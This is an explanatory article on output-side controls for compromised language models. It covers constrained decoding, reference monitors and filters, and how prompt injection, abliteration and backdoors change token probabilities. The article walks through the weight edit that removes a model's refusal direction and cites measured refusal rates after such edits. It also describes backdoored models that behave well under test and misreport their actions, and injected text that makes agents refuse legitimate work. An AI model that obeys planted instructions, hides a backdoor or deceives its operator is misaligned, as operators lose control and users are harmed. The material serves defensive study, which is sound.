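# Output-side controls when a language model is compromised

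## What a compromised model is and where output-side controls act

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each fragment in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. The fragments are called tokens, and the results are called token probabilities. Companies now connect these models to email accounts, databases and payment systems, so a model's output can trigger actions as well as appear in a chat window. Whoever deploys a model this way is its operator. A compromised model is one whose outputs serve an attacker's aims instead of the operator's, because the attacker either planted text that the model took in or changed the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour.

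An output-side control is any safeguard that acts after the model has computed its token probabilities and before its output takes effect. Many familiar safety measures act earlier. Training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its probabilities, and an instruction such as "never reveal confidential data" works only if the model follows it, so neither can be relied on when the model is compromised. An output-side control may still work, depending on where it acts and what it checks.

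### One request, from weights to action

In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an assistant to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email back the summary. The document contains a line telling the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and send internal data to a stranger's address.

The serving software loads the weights onto a graphics processor before the request arrives. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how vLLM, an open-source serving engine, then handles the request. The engine converts the prompt into token numbers and runs the weights over them in one forward pass, which produces a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The engine then draws a token according to the operator's sampling settings, appends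 it to the text and repeats the process until it reaches an end marker, a length limit or a stop string that the operator has set. The user's request and the vendor's document both enter the forward pass as tokens, and both influence every score.

A control can first act after the model has scored the possible next tokens and before one is drawn. Constrained decoding does this by setting the probability of every token that would break a given grammar to zero. vLLM implements it by replacing those tokens' scores with minus infinity. In Gordic's toy example, the only permitted answers are "Positive" and "Negative". If each token is a single character, the engine masks everything except "P" and "N" at the start, and once it has drawn "P" it masks everything except "o". A small state machine tracks the position in the grammar and, without using the model's weights, marks each token 1 if it is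 allowed and 0 if not.

When generation ends, the engine has a finished text that two kinds of control can check. One is a learned filter, a classifier trained to block text it classifies as harmful. The other compares the text with what a trusted model would produce. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) train a small "guide" model only on text from the intended domain, such as medical questions. Their system withholds a response when the main model gives it a much higher probability than the guide does.

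If the text contains a request to use a tool, a parser extracts it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that the model returns the name of a function and its arguments, and the developer's own code decides what to run. In the vendor example, the model produces structured text that names the email function and an address, and the application sends the email. A strict mode uses OpenAI's structured outputs feature to make the arguments conform to a schema that the developer has declared. But if the schema accepts any string as a recipient, it accepts the stranger's address as well as the user's.

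The last point where an output-side control can act is between the parser and the tool. There, a reference monitor, a small program outside the model, approves or refuses each proposed action by fixed rules. FORGE, the monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built, records which documents and messages may have influenced each proposed action. One of its example rules denies any email to an outside recipient if that record includes both untrusted input and sensitive data. The email with the internal data meets both conditions, so the monitor blocks it. If the monitor had allowed the call, the tool would have sent the email, and no output-side control could have recalled it.

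Constrained decoding, schemas and reference monitors are structural controls, which enforce fixed rules about form, type or permitted action without evaluating meaning. A learned filter classifies outputs by their meaning, so it can cover a wider range of problems, but it is itself a trained model and can make errors of its own.

### Four degrees of compromise

An attacker can steer a session through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the model reads, such as a vendor's document. The attacker controls only that part of the input, so the influence is indirect, and the model may ignore the instructions. The influence lasts only as long as the text stays in the model's context. A new session is unaffected unless the application has saved the text and feeds it back in.

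**Weights with refusal removed.** Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove the internal direction associated with refusing requests. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports that the edit needs no retraining, that it has worked on the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen model families, and that public repositories hold many edited copies. An operator might install one by mistake, or on purpose because the original refused too much. The change affects every session until the operator replaces the weights. It gives an attacker only limited control, because it doesn't give the model a new aim and the output still depends on the prompt. But the model is less likely to refuse a harmful request, whether it comes from a user or from planted text.

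The edit may also work only partly. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) removed the refusal direction from four open-source reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Harmful compliance rose in all four, but less reliably than in earlier work on models without such reasoning, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% in relative terms. They removed the direction from the models' activations at run time and left the stored weights unchanged. An outsider would need access to the serving software to do that.

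**Weights trained to serve an attacker.** A backdoor is behaviour trained into the weights that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Whoever planted it controls the output on triggered inputs for as long as anyone uses those weights. The model can behave well on all other inputs, so it may pass every test the operator runs. Screening incoming prompts for the trigger is one defence, but it has a theoretical limit. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) constructs a model that shares a secret key with malicious users. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, in a feasible amount of time) can tell those users' prompts from innocent ones. In a variant of the proof, the key is public and the result holds even though the filter knows it. The models in these proofs are mathematical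 constructions that nobody has trained, and Ball and colleagues grant that models which cooperate with malicious users may be uncommon nowadays. Still, an operator who suspects a backdoor cannot rely on catching it at the input, so more of the protection has to come from controls on the output.

**An attacker who runs the serving software** does not need to influence the token probabilities. vLLM applies its mask only when a request carries a configuration for it, as Gordic describes, so the attacker can leave the mask out. The attacker can also insert tokens that the sampler never drew, report false probabilities or skip the filter, and keeps this control until the operator regains the machine. A monitor on another machine may still work, because a hijacked engine can only send it arbitrary requests, which a hostile model could also do. Whether it does work depends on its trusted base, the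 components that must function correctly for a safeguard's guarantee to hold.

### Weights on the attacker's own machine

Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home has the same control as that last attacker, without having broken into anything. They choose the engine, so they can run the model with no mask, filter or monitor. No output-side control works here, however good its mathematics, and the case is common because abliterated models are publicly available. Once a capable enough model can be downloaded, these controls cannot prevent any harm that needs only text, such as instructions for making a weapon.

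The question of which controls survive therefore arises only where the operator still runs the system, regardless of where the weights came from. Output-side controls can address the problem when a hospital unknowingly downloads a backdoored model and serves it behind its own mask and monitor, but not when an attacker runs the same model on a laptop. Banks and email providers will still have their own defences against whatever the attacker sends from that laptop, but those are ordinary computer security and would be the same if a person had typed the requests.

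### Assuming the worst about the probabilities

Injected text, abliteration and backdoors differ in the resources they require, how hard they are to detect and how long they last, but they all change the probabilities from which the engine draws the next token and leave the rest of the operator's software unchanged. A security argument can therefore ignore how the model was compromised and assume adversarial token probabilities, meaning that the attacker chooses the whole distribution over the vocabulary at every step, knowing the prompt, the text so far and the rules of every control. The attacker can put all the probability on a single token each time and so dictate the output word for word, within the limits set by the controls.

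Real attackers usually have less power than this. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested injected instructions on two small open models. Even with no defence in place, the more susceptible model proposed the attacker's action in only 86% of episodes. Overstating the attacker's power doesn't undermine a guarantee, because whatever holds against an attacker who chooses everything also holds against one who chooses less. In the paper's simulations, a "fully compromised model" obeys the attacker with probability 1 and works through an entire library of attacks. This assumption is similar but slightly milder, because the library is finite.

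Constrained decoding gives the simplest case of a guarantee that holds under this assumption. Let p(v) be the probability that the model assigns to token v, and let A be the set of tokens the grammar allows at this point. The engine draws from a new distribution p′ in which

- p′(v) = p(v) / S for each v in A, where S is the total probability of the tokens in A;
- p′(v) = 0 for every other v.

A token outside A has probability zero whatever p was, provided that S is greater than zero. Otherwise, the engine has to stop instead of drawing a token. This holds for a healthy model, a backdoored one and one compromised by an attack nobody has yet invented. A defence that works by recognising attacks doesn't have this generality, because its designers have to know or guess what attacks look like.

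Palumbo and colleagues reason the same way about actions. They treat the component that proposes an action as a black box and assume nothing about why it proposed the action. Their argument depends on two conditions outside the model: every relevant proposal must reach the monitor before it takes effect, and the facts the monitor relies on must be accurate.

For the comparison with a trusted model, let L(y|x) be the probability that the main model gives response y to prompt x, and G(y) the probability that the trusted model, or guide, gives y without seeing the prompt. The system of Emde and colleagues draws a response from the main model and releases it only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), where N is the response's length in tokens and k is a threshold that the operator sets. It tries up to T times and then abstains. The chance of drawing and releasing y is at most 2^(kN) · G(y) on any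 one try, and therefore at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y) over all tries. This bound does not depend on L(y|x). An attacker who raises L(y|x) to 1 for a forbidden response only makes the system reject it. The bound requires the engine to draw from the same probabilities that it reports to the check, so it covers the first three degrees of compromise but not an attacker who runs the serving software.

A structural control lets through a permitted set of outputs or actions. When the token probabilities are adversarial, the operator has to expect the worst member of that set. If the email schema accepts any address, the model can send email to the attacker, and a proof that every call will be well-formed does not prevent this.

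### Guarantees and measured rates

Claims about safeguards are either guarantees or measured rates, and the two are easy to confuse. A guarantee is a statement that no permitted output breaks a stated rule or, in Emde and colleagues' work, that the probability of a given forbidden output stays below a stated number. A measured rate is how often harmful outputs got through in a particular test.

Aljumaily and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed against a defence that marks untrusted text as such and adds a language model prompted to detect injections. None of the 156 attack episodes against Qwen2.5-7B succeeded (95% interval 0–2%). With the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the attacker reached the goal in 10% of episodes despite the same defence. They point out that the attacks were static, so the defence remains untested against an attacker who adjusts the wording until the detector misses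 it.

In a planning example from Emde and colleagues, an operator who handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden response a year needs the probability of such a response to be about 10⁻⁹ per request. A test of 156 episodes is far too small to establish that. The detector's perfect record is consistent with a true attack success rate of 2%, which would mean one success every five seconds at ten attacks a second.

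A guarantee covers only the rule as written. If FORGE's policy denies an action, that action never executes, provided that the monitor sees every relevant action and has accurate facts, but an action that the policy wrongly allows goes through. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, adding FORGE to a defence that repeats the user's request in the prompt cut successful attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. If both conditions held during the test, the remaining 0.9% consisted of harmful actions that the policy did not forbid, which is consistent with the guarantee. Some harms may never fit into a rule, such as a false sentence in a report that the assistant had permission to write. For those harms, a measured rate is the only evidence available.

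Much of the disagreement over output-side controls comes down to which kind of evidence people are prepared to rely on, and for which part of the pipeline:

- Proponents of constrained decoding want to make bad outputs impossible to generate, by shrinking the grammar until little harm fits inside it.
- Others would let the model write what it likes and put the guarantee in a reference monitor, on the view that the damage worth preventing is done by actions.
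- The case for learned filters is that much harm lies in the meaning of a text, which no grammar or permission list captures, so a filter with a low error rate beats a proof about syntax.
- Those who favour comparison with trusted models would release only what a model outside the attacker's influence also finds reasonably probable.
- Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot secure safety by themselves, because in some settings no efficient filter can tell a harmful output from a harmless one.

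## How injected text and weight edits change a model's output

Injected text changes a model's token probabilities by adding to its input, while abliteration changes them by editing its weights. Both work because of how a transformer, the kind of network used in most current language models, represents the text it is processing.

### One stream of tokens

In the vendor example, a person reading the document would know that the line about sending internal data came from the vendor, not the user. The model receives the request and the document as one sequence of tokens. It looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token in a single table. The word "send" gets the same vector whether the user typed it or the vendor planted it.

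*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) describes how a language model processes text. Each token has a running vector, called its residual stream, which starts as the token's vector in the model's embedding table. In each layer, an attention step adds a vector computed from the running vectors of that token and all earlier tokens, and a second step adds one computed from that token's running vector alone. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into scores for the next token. This computation has no separate channel for instructions, so a sentence in the vendor's document can influence the scores in the same way as a sentence in the user's request.

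Ordinary software often keeps commands and data in separate channels. A program can send a database a command and, separately, the customer name it applies to, and the database will never run the name as code. Chat applications imitate this by placing marker tokens around the user's turn or a retrieved document. But the markers are tokens too, and they affect later computation only through attention, as any other text does. The model has to learn in training to give instructions in one place more weight than instructions in another. This learned tendency may be strong for some wordings and weak for others, and the serving software doesn't enforce it.

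*When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) lists the main attempts to separate trusted from untrusted text: ranking sources by privilege, marking or delimiting untrusted passages, and giving the model a structured query interface. Rankings and marks help only to the extent that the model follows them. Greater capability may not help either. The paper notes that on BIPIA, a benchmark for injected text, more capable models were more susceptible on text tasks, though this may not hold for current models.

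A model's internal state holds some trace of an injection. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) measures how far apart attacked and unattacked states lie along a chosen direction, then alters the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) along that direction to suppress the attack. A direction learned from synthetic tool outputs made almost no difference on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where attacks succeeded 33.8% of the time with the intervention and 34.6% without it. It also did little against instructions planted in an agent's memory, which responded to a different direction. Obfuscated wording weakened the intervention further, and relearning the direction from obfuscated examples recovered only part of the effect. The form of the trace therefore varies with the channel and the wording, and neither the model nor the operator can read it reliably.

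Injected text can also make a model refuse legitimate work. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* studies this attack on agents and reports that telling them to put caution first backfired most in the models that were otherwise robust. Filters and monitors don't help here, because blocking an output doesn't get the refused work done.

### The refusal direction

Refusal has a much simpler internal form than injected instructions, at least in the 13 open chat models that Arditi and colleagues examined. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the residual-stream vectors for each group, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. This gave a candidate direction for each layer at each of several token positions. They kept the candidate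 that best prevented refusals when removed and caused them when added, while changing other behaviour as little as possible. Scaled to length 1, this candidate is the refusal direction r.

Any vector h in the residual stream has a component along r, whose size is rᵀh, and a remainder at right angles to r. Removing the component leaves

h′ = h − r rᵀh.

For a two-dimensional example, let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let h = (2, 1).

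- The size of the component along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
- The component itself is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6).
- Subtracting it gives h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6).
- The new vector has no component along r, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.

Here the subtraction removes one of two dimensions. A real residual stream has thousands, and the subtraction removes only one of them, which is why the model can stop refusing requests but keep most of its other abilities.

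The same operation works on the weights. A matrix W that writes to the residual stream turns an input x into Wx and adds the result to the stream. Abliteration replaces W with

W′ = W − r rᵀW.

Since rᵀr = 1, we get rᵀW′ = rᵀW − rᵀW = 0, so the edited matrix writes nothing along r for any input. If W is the two-dimensional identity matrix, W′ has the rows (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36), and it turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), as before. Arditi and colleagues show that editing every matrix that writes to the stream is equivalent to removing the component along r from every activation while the model runs. Once saved, the edited weights need no special serving software.

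Removing or adding r changes whether a model refuses, which is causal evidence that r is involved in refusal. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, and removing r largely stopped these refusals. Adding r made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. It is less clear what r represents, and Arditi's team allow that it might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

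Text can also act on r. In the smallest Qwen model, the team found that adding an adversarial string to a harmful request suppressed r until the model represented the request much like a harmless one. This was one string on one model, but it suggests that hostile text can sometimes suppress r for a single prompt, whereas abliteration removes it permanently.

### How much refusal remains

Arditi and colleagues tested three Qwen models on HarmBench, a set of 159 harmful requests. The unedited models complied with 7.0–9.5% of the requests, and the edited ones with 78.0–84.3%. The edited Llama-2 models complied with 4.4–22.6% when they had their default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and with 61.0–79.9% when they didn't. An operator's instructions can therefore still restrain some edited models, but the Qwen results changed little with the prompt, so operators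 can't rely on this.

The damage to other abilities was small. In the largest model of each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics moved by at most 1.5 percentage points in either direction. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The team attributes the drop to TruthfulQA's questions about misinformation and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse.

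Later tools gave less consistent results. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, tried four public tools on 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. He edited eight of the models with a tool that automatically searches for the best settings, then counted their refusals on 100 harmful prompts. The counts ranged from 2 for Zephyr-7B to 54 for StableLM-2-12B. Zephyr's low count is hard to attribute to the edit, because its developers had trained it without much regard for safety and it may have refused little to begin with. The counts also depend on detecting phrases such as "I cannot", which edited models often keep in answers that go on to comply. When Young checked 900 responses to a separate set of harmful prompts, phrase matching labeled 72.2% as non-refusals, while a trained classifier labeled 95.7% as non-refusals.

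The edits reduced mathematical performance most and left general knowledge nearly intact. On GSM8K, a test of school word problems, one tool lowered Yi-1.5-9B's score from 70.89% to 52.08%, while another raised it slightly, to 72.40%. Each result comes from a single run, but the loss of almost 19 points far exceeds the test's sampling error of about 1.3 points.

By 2026 the developer of a newer method claimed that direction-based edits increasingly fail on recent models. The newer method numerically optimises each chosen weight matrix so that the matrix's outputs on harmful prompts resemble its outputs on harmless ones, without using a refusal direction. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested the claim on five pairs of open models, each an older and a newer release from one developer. The study applied three or four direction-based edits and one optimisation-based edit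 to every model, with the same search budget and the same limit on how far its behaviour on harmless prompts could drift. The WildGuard classifier then judged whether each model refused 972 harmful prompts not used in the search.

| Model | Refused before the edit | After direction-based edits | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76.8% | 3.9–47.4% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 14.0–74.3% | 40.4% |
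| Gemma-2-27B | 88.3% | 45.2–73.8% | 26.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 40.4–90.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 83.2% | 3.6–33.5% | 13.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 41.7–68.3% | 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409 | 55.7% | 3.7–32.8% | 4.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 4.0–28.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 12.2–52.6% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 18.0–73.8% | 18.9% |

Newer releases did not consistently keep more of their refusals than older ones. After direction-based edits, the newer OLMo model refused on average 36.9 points more often than the older one, but the newer Mistral model refused 1.2 points less often than its predecessor. Many of the differences could be noise. When Young repeated the search on the two smallest models with a new random seed, refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and once by 25.2. The OLMo increase was the only difference between releases that was distinguishable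 from this noise under both of his noise models.

These figures probably overstate how much refusal an operator can expect from an abliterated model. The same study tested eight edited models published by others, and four of them refused less than Young's best edit of the same original. The published edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for Young's best edit, and lost almost no additional ability. Across Young's 42 edited models, average scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points.

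Fewer refusals do not mean an equal increase in harm. When a second classifier checked the responses that WildGuard had not labelled as refusals, it judged about three quarters of them harmful. The edit also does not make a model more capable. *Willing but Unable* (2026) abliterated coding models of several sizes and asked them to introduce security flaws into real Python files. According to Young's summary, the edited models complied, but their success depended on their size.

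An abliterated model may also look normal in a general safety test. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) describes an edit to Kimi K2, a large open model, that removed its refusals of cybersecurity requests but left its other refusals in place. The same approach worked unevenly across 24 models from 10 developers. An operator who tests a downloaded model with a few questions about drugs and weapons would miss such an edit.

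Reasoning models are harder to edit cleanly, and Yamaguchi and colleagues offer evidence about why. They had each model write five separate chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and then generate five answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain were much more alike than answers that shared only a prompt, so part of the decision to refuse takes place in the model's written reasoning. In one small model, one opening led to almost complete compliance and another, which differed by only a few words, led to none. A chat model without such reasoning has to decide whether to refuse by the time it starts its answer, which gives the edit a narrower target.

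### Training that resists the edit

Before releasing a model, developers can try to make its refusals harder to remove. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) observed that ordinary refusals are short and all alike, which may be why they leave such a concentrated signal. The researchers wrote longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts, each with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason, then trained three small models on these and 5,711 ordinary exchanges.

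Abliteration cut Llama-2-7B's refusal rate on 550 harmful questions from 100% to 20.7% when the model had ordinary refusals, but only to 92.7% after the extended training. The refusal rates of two Qwen2.5 models fell to 15.1% and 13.6% without the training, and to 90.9% and 96.7% with it. The training lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by up to 1.3 points. Abliterating the trained models did more damage. Llama-2-7B lost a further 4.6 points and gave coherent answers only 89.1% of the time.

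But the test covered only edits that remove one direction at a time, and the defence works by spreading refusal over several. An edit that removes many directions, or that doesn't use directions at all, might be more effective against it. Young's review of earlier work gives some reason to expect this. It describes defences against malicious retraining that did badly when an attacker searched for the best abliteration. The attacks still succeeded 79–98% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 99% with no defence. Defences aimed at abliteration itself look better in the same review. One that trains the model while its refusal direction is under attack reduced the attack's success rate from 53% to 10% on Llama-3-8B.

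Another approach is to build safety in from the start of training. In *Safety Pretraining*, developers trained versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on different mixtures of data. The full recipe filters out unsafe text, rewrites some of it as cautionary material, tags harmful passages and adds examples of refusals. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) later compared six of these versions with four ordinary open models, giving each 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after removing a refusal direction at run time. Of the six, the version trained with the full recipe lost the least refusal. A version with only the filtering and rewriting refused the largest number of harmful prompts before the edit but lost many of those refusals afterwards, so a high refusal rate in an ordinary test doesn't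 show that refusal will survive this kind of edit.

Testing each model on fifty harmful prompts can reveal a large drop in refusals but not a small one, and the result depends on the edit as well as the model. Agnihotri and colleagues found no loss of refusal in Qwen3, but in Young's 2025 comparison, an edited Qwen3-8B refused only 25 of 100 harmful prompts. Resistance to one published edit is a measured rate, as defined in the previous section, and is weak evidence of what an attacker with more time would achieve.

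### Compliant models and deceptive ones

Abliterated and backdoored models both have altered weights, but they are likely to cause different problems. The formula for W′ uses only the original weights and r, which comes from averages over harmful and harmless requests. It doesn't add an attacker's address, a trigger phrase or a plan to mislead the operator. An abliterated model complies with whoever asks, including the operator. A backdoor comes from training, where the attacker chooses the examples and can reward any behaviour, such as behaving well during tests or giving false reports about what the model has done.

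The evidence is limited but fits this picture. Arditi and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which the edit did not seem to change a model's personality or its behaviour outside refusal. Reported side effects are the drop on TruthfulQA and, in a study cited in Young's review, more optimistic decisions on a task that had never prompted refusals. These findings give an operator reason to expect somewhat less accurate answers, but neither is evidence of deception. The review describes one exception, in which developers trained models to answer most hazardous requests with convincing falsehoods if anyone removes their refusals, so an abliterated copy would deceive the person who edited it.

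An operator can usually detect an abliterated model by sending it a broad set of harmful requests, because the edit does nothing to conceal the model's compliance, but a backdoored model can pass the same test. Tests of learned filters have a similar limit. When researchers measure a filter's error rate on text from an abliterated model, nothing has shaped that text to get past the filter. The error rate may be much higher for a model trained with that filter in mind.

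How a model was compromised also affects how far to trust what it says about itself. An operator could ask a model to list any instructions it found in a document before acting on them. An abliterated model should do this about as well as the original did, although the planted text may still mislead it. A backdoored model's answer is worthless as evidence. Self-reports are weak evidence even without deception. Agnihotri and colleagues asked models to judge whether responses to harmful prompts were refusals, and SmolLM2 and GLM-4 classed nearly all the responses from their own families as refusals, including some that an outside judge had marked as compliance.

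An operator also can't tell from a file's description which kind of model it contains. Someone could abliterate a model, add a backdoor and publish it as merely abliterated. An operator who has the original weights can partly check for this. The original abliteration procedure changes a weight matrix W by W′ − W = −r(rᵀW). This difference has rank one, meaning that every column is a multiple of the single vector r, and the procedure uses the same r in every matrix. If the published weights differ from the original weights in exactly this way, apart from rounding, the edit can contain little else. The check is weaker for newer edits. The optimisation-based edit in Young's study changes each chosen matrix by a separately fitted update of rank 50, which could hold much more than the removal of refusal.

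### Whether abliteration raises obedience to injected text

No published study seems to have measured this. Young's review, which covers abliteration methods, defences and side effects, mentions none. The studies described above put harmful requests to the model directly, as a user would, rather than in a document or web page that the model reads during another task.

Much injected text asks for nothing that looks harmful, so a model that refuses less won't necessarily obey it more. "Forward this file to the following address" is an ordinary request, and a model that obeys it has mistaken the vendor's instruction for the user's. Refusal may play no part in that mistake, in which case removing r would change little. The edit should matter more when the planted instruction is plainly harmful, such as an order to write malware, because refusal might then have stopped it. Abliteration might even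 help against planted text that tries to make an agent refuse legitimate work.

A simple test would be to run the original and the abliterated copy of one model on the same agent tasks, with the same planted instructions, and report the results separately for instructions that look harmful and those that look ordinary. If the abliterated copy follows only the harmful-looking instructions more often, the lost refusals explain the difference. If it follows more of the ordinary-looking ones too, the edit has also damaged whatever the model had learned about whose text to follow.

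## The case for limiting what the model can generate

If every output a system can produce is acceptable, it doesn't matter what its model was trained to do or whose instructions the model is following. Constrained decoding limits the model to a permitted set of outputs, so the operator can check whether any of them would do harm if the worst possible model chose it.

Some real tasks nearly meet this condition. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a customer service chatbot that can only choose from a fixed list of actions, such as retrieving a link to the customer's last order or referring the customer to the password-change page. If ordinary software looks up the order, a backdoored model can send a customer to the wrong page, but it cannot offer a refund or reveal someone else's order.

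The argument has two premises. One is that the mask excludes everything outside the permitted set, which is a matter of mathematics and engineering. The other is that everything inside the set is acceptable, which depends on the task and is much harder to ensure.

### From the grammar's state to the next token

XGrammar's *Constrained Decoding* documents the procedure as an open-source library carries it out. The library first compiles the operator's grammar. The following steps then repeat for each token:

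1. A matcher keeps a state that records how far the text has progressed through the grammar. For a nested format such as JSON, the state has to include the brackets that are still open.
2. From this state, the matcher works out which tokens could come next and still leave some way to complete a valid output. It allows the end marker only if the text is already complete.
3. The matcher writes the result as a mask, and the engine uses it to set every disallowed score to minus infinity.
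4. The engine exponentiates each score and divides by the total, a step called renormalisation. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so only the allowed tokens keep any probability, in the same proportions to one another as before.
5. The engine samples a token, and the matcher uses it to update the state.

*Attention Meets Reachability* (Alpay and Senturk, 2026) proves that any output this loop finishes with the end marker is valid. After each sampled token, the text is the beginning of at least one valid output, and the end marker is available only when the text is itself valid. The proof assumes nothing about the model except that its scores are real numbers.

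They also show that two grammars describing the same set of outputs always produce the same masks. An operator can therefore judge a grammar by what it permits, although some ways of writing it are far slower to process. Speed is rarely an obstacle for common formats. The llama.cpp project, which develops an engine for running models locally, reports that a library called LLGuidance takes an average of 50 microseconds per mask on a JSON benchmark with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. According to LLGuidance's *llg go brrr*, OpenAI had switched to the same library for its structured outputs by May 2025.

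### A forbidden token at 0.9989

Suppose a compromised model must decide whether to approve a payment, and the grammar accepts only "allow" and "deny". The model puts nearly all its probability on a third token, which would begin some other text.

| Token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden token | 0.9989 | 0 |
| "allow" | 0.001 | 0.909 |
| "deny" | 0.0001 | 0.091 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of S = 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0011. Dividing each probability by S gives 0.001 / 0.0011 ≈ 0.909 for "allow" and 0.0001 / 0.0011 ≈ 0.091 for "deny". The forbidden token's final probability would be zero even if the model had given it 0.999999.

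But "allow" is still ten times as likely as "deny", as it was before the mask. The mask contains no information about whether this payment should go ahead. An attacker who controls the probabilities would put everything on "allow" and nothing on the forbidden token. If the payment is fraudulent, the constraint achieves nothing, because one of the two outputs it permits is unacceptable.

*Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) measures how much choice a mask leaves the model by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed tokens at each step. The payment decision comes to one bit, while an unconstrained 300-token email from a vocabulary of 128,000 comes to about 5,100 bits. When the total is small, an operator can inspect every permitted output, which nobody could do for the email. Those outputs can still be harmful, since one bit is enough to approve a fraudulent payment.

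The mask also changes how often an uncompromised model gives each valid answer. Alpay and Senturk construct a case where the only valid outputs are "a" and "ba". The model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time. After "a" it stops 10% of the time, and after "b" it continues with "a" 1% of the time. Without the mask, it produces "a" with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and "ba" with probability 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004, so "ba" should make up about 6% of valid outputs. With the mask, "ba" appears 40% of the time, because the mask allows either first token and then forces the rest. In a similar example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a string that should have probability 1/17 gets 1/2.

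An engine could avoid this distortion by generating without constraints and discarding invalid outputs, which leaves the same permitted set. In the example above, that would take an average of about 16 attempts per valid output, and a compromised model could make every attempt fail. The distortion affects the quality of an uncompromised model's answers but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

### When the scores or the mask go wrong

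The proof assumes real-number scores, but computer arithmetic also includes infinities and a value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from undefined operations such as infinity minus infinity. An attacker who alters the weights could cause the model to produce these values. If even one allowed token has a score of NaN, the total S is NaN, and so is every probability. If all the allowed tokens score minus infinity, S is zero and the division is undefined. What the engine samples in these cases depends on its code.

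How an engine applies the mask also matters. Alpay and Senturk define masking as adding minus infinity to the disallowed scores. For finite scores, this gives the same result as overwriting them with minus infinity, which is how XGrammar describes masking. But if a disallowed token has a score of plus infinity, addition produces NaN, while overwriting still produces minus infinity. A careful engine would refuse to sample unless every allowed score is finite, and would check that the sampled token was allowed by the mask.

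**Endless valid output.** Constrained decoding guarantees valid output only if the output finishes. JSON permits any amount of whitespace between fields, so a model can produce spaces forever without breaking the grammar. wallashss (2025), a vLLM contributor, reported this with Mistral models and proposed a setting that forbids the whitespace, and vLLM now has such an option. In *OpenAI gpt-5-mini with_structured_output returns malformed JSON filled with whitespace*, a user of OpenAI's service describes the same symptom, with an unclosed object that ran to tens of thousands of characters. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that infinite repetition is a general failure of the technique and is more common in smaller models.

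These models were presumably not compromised, and a compromised one could do the same deliberately. A length limit stops the run but leaves an unfinished output, which may not be in the permitted set, so the application has to discard it. A grammar that limits every repetition is safer, because it also limits the length of every valid output.

Engines handle errors differently, even when they use the same grammar library. When LLGuidance is in an error state, vLLM logs a warning and allows only the end marker, so the output stops. According to its documentation, llama.cpp prints the error and continues generating. Continuing may be reasonable for ordinary use, since a malformed answer is often better than none, but it is the wrong default for security because the application keeps receiving text that is no longer guaranteed to follow the grammar.

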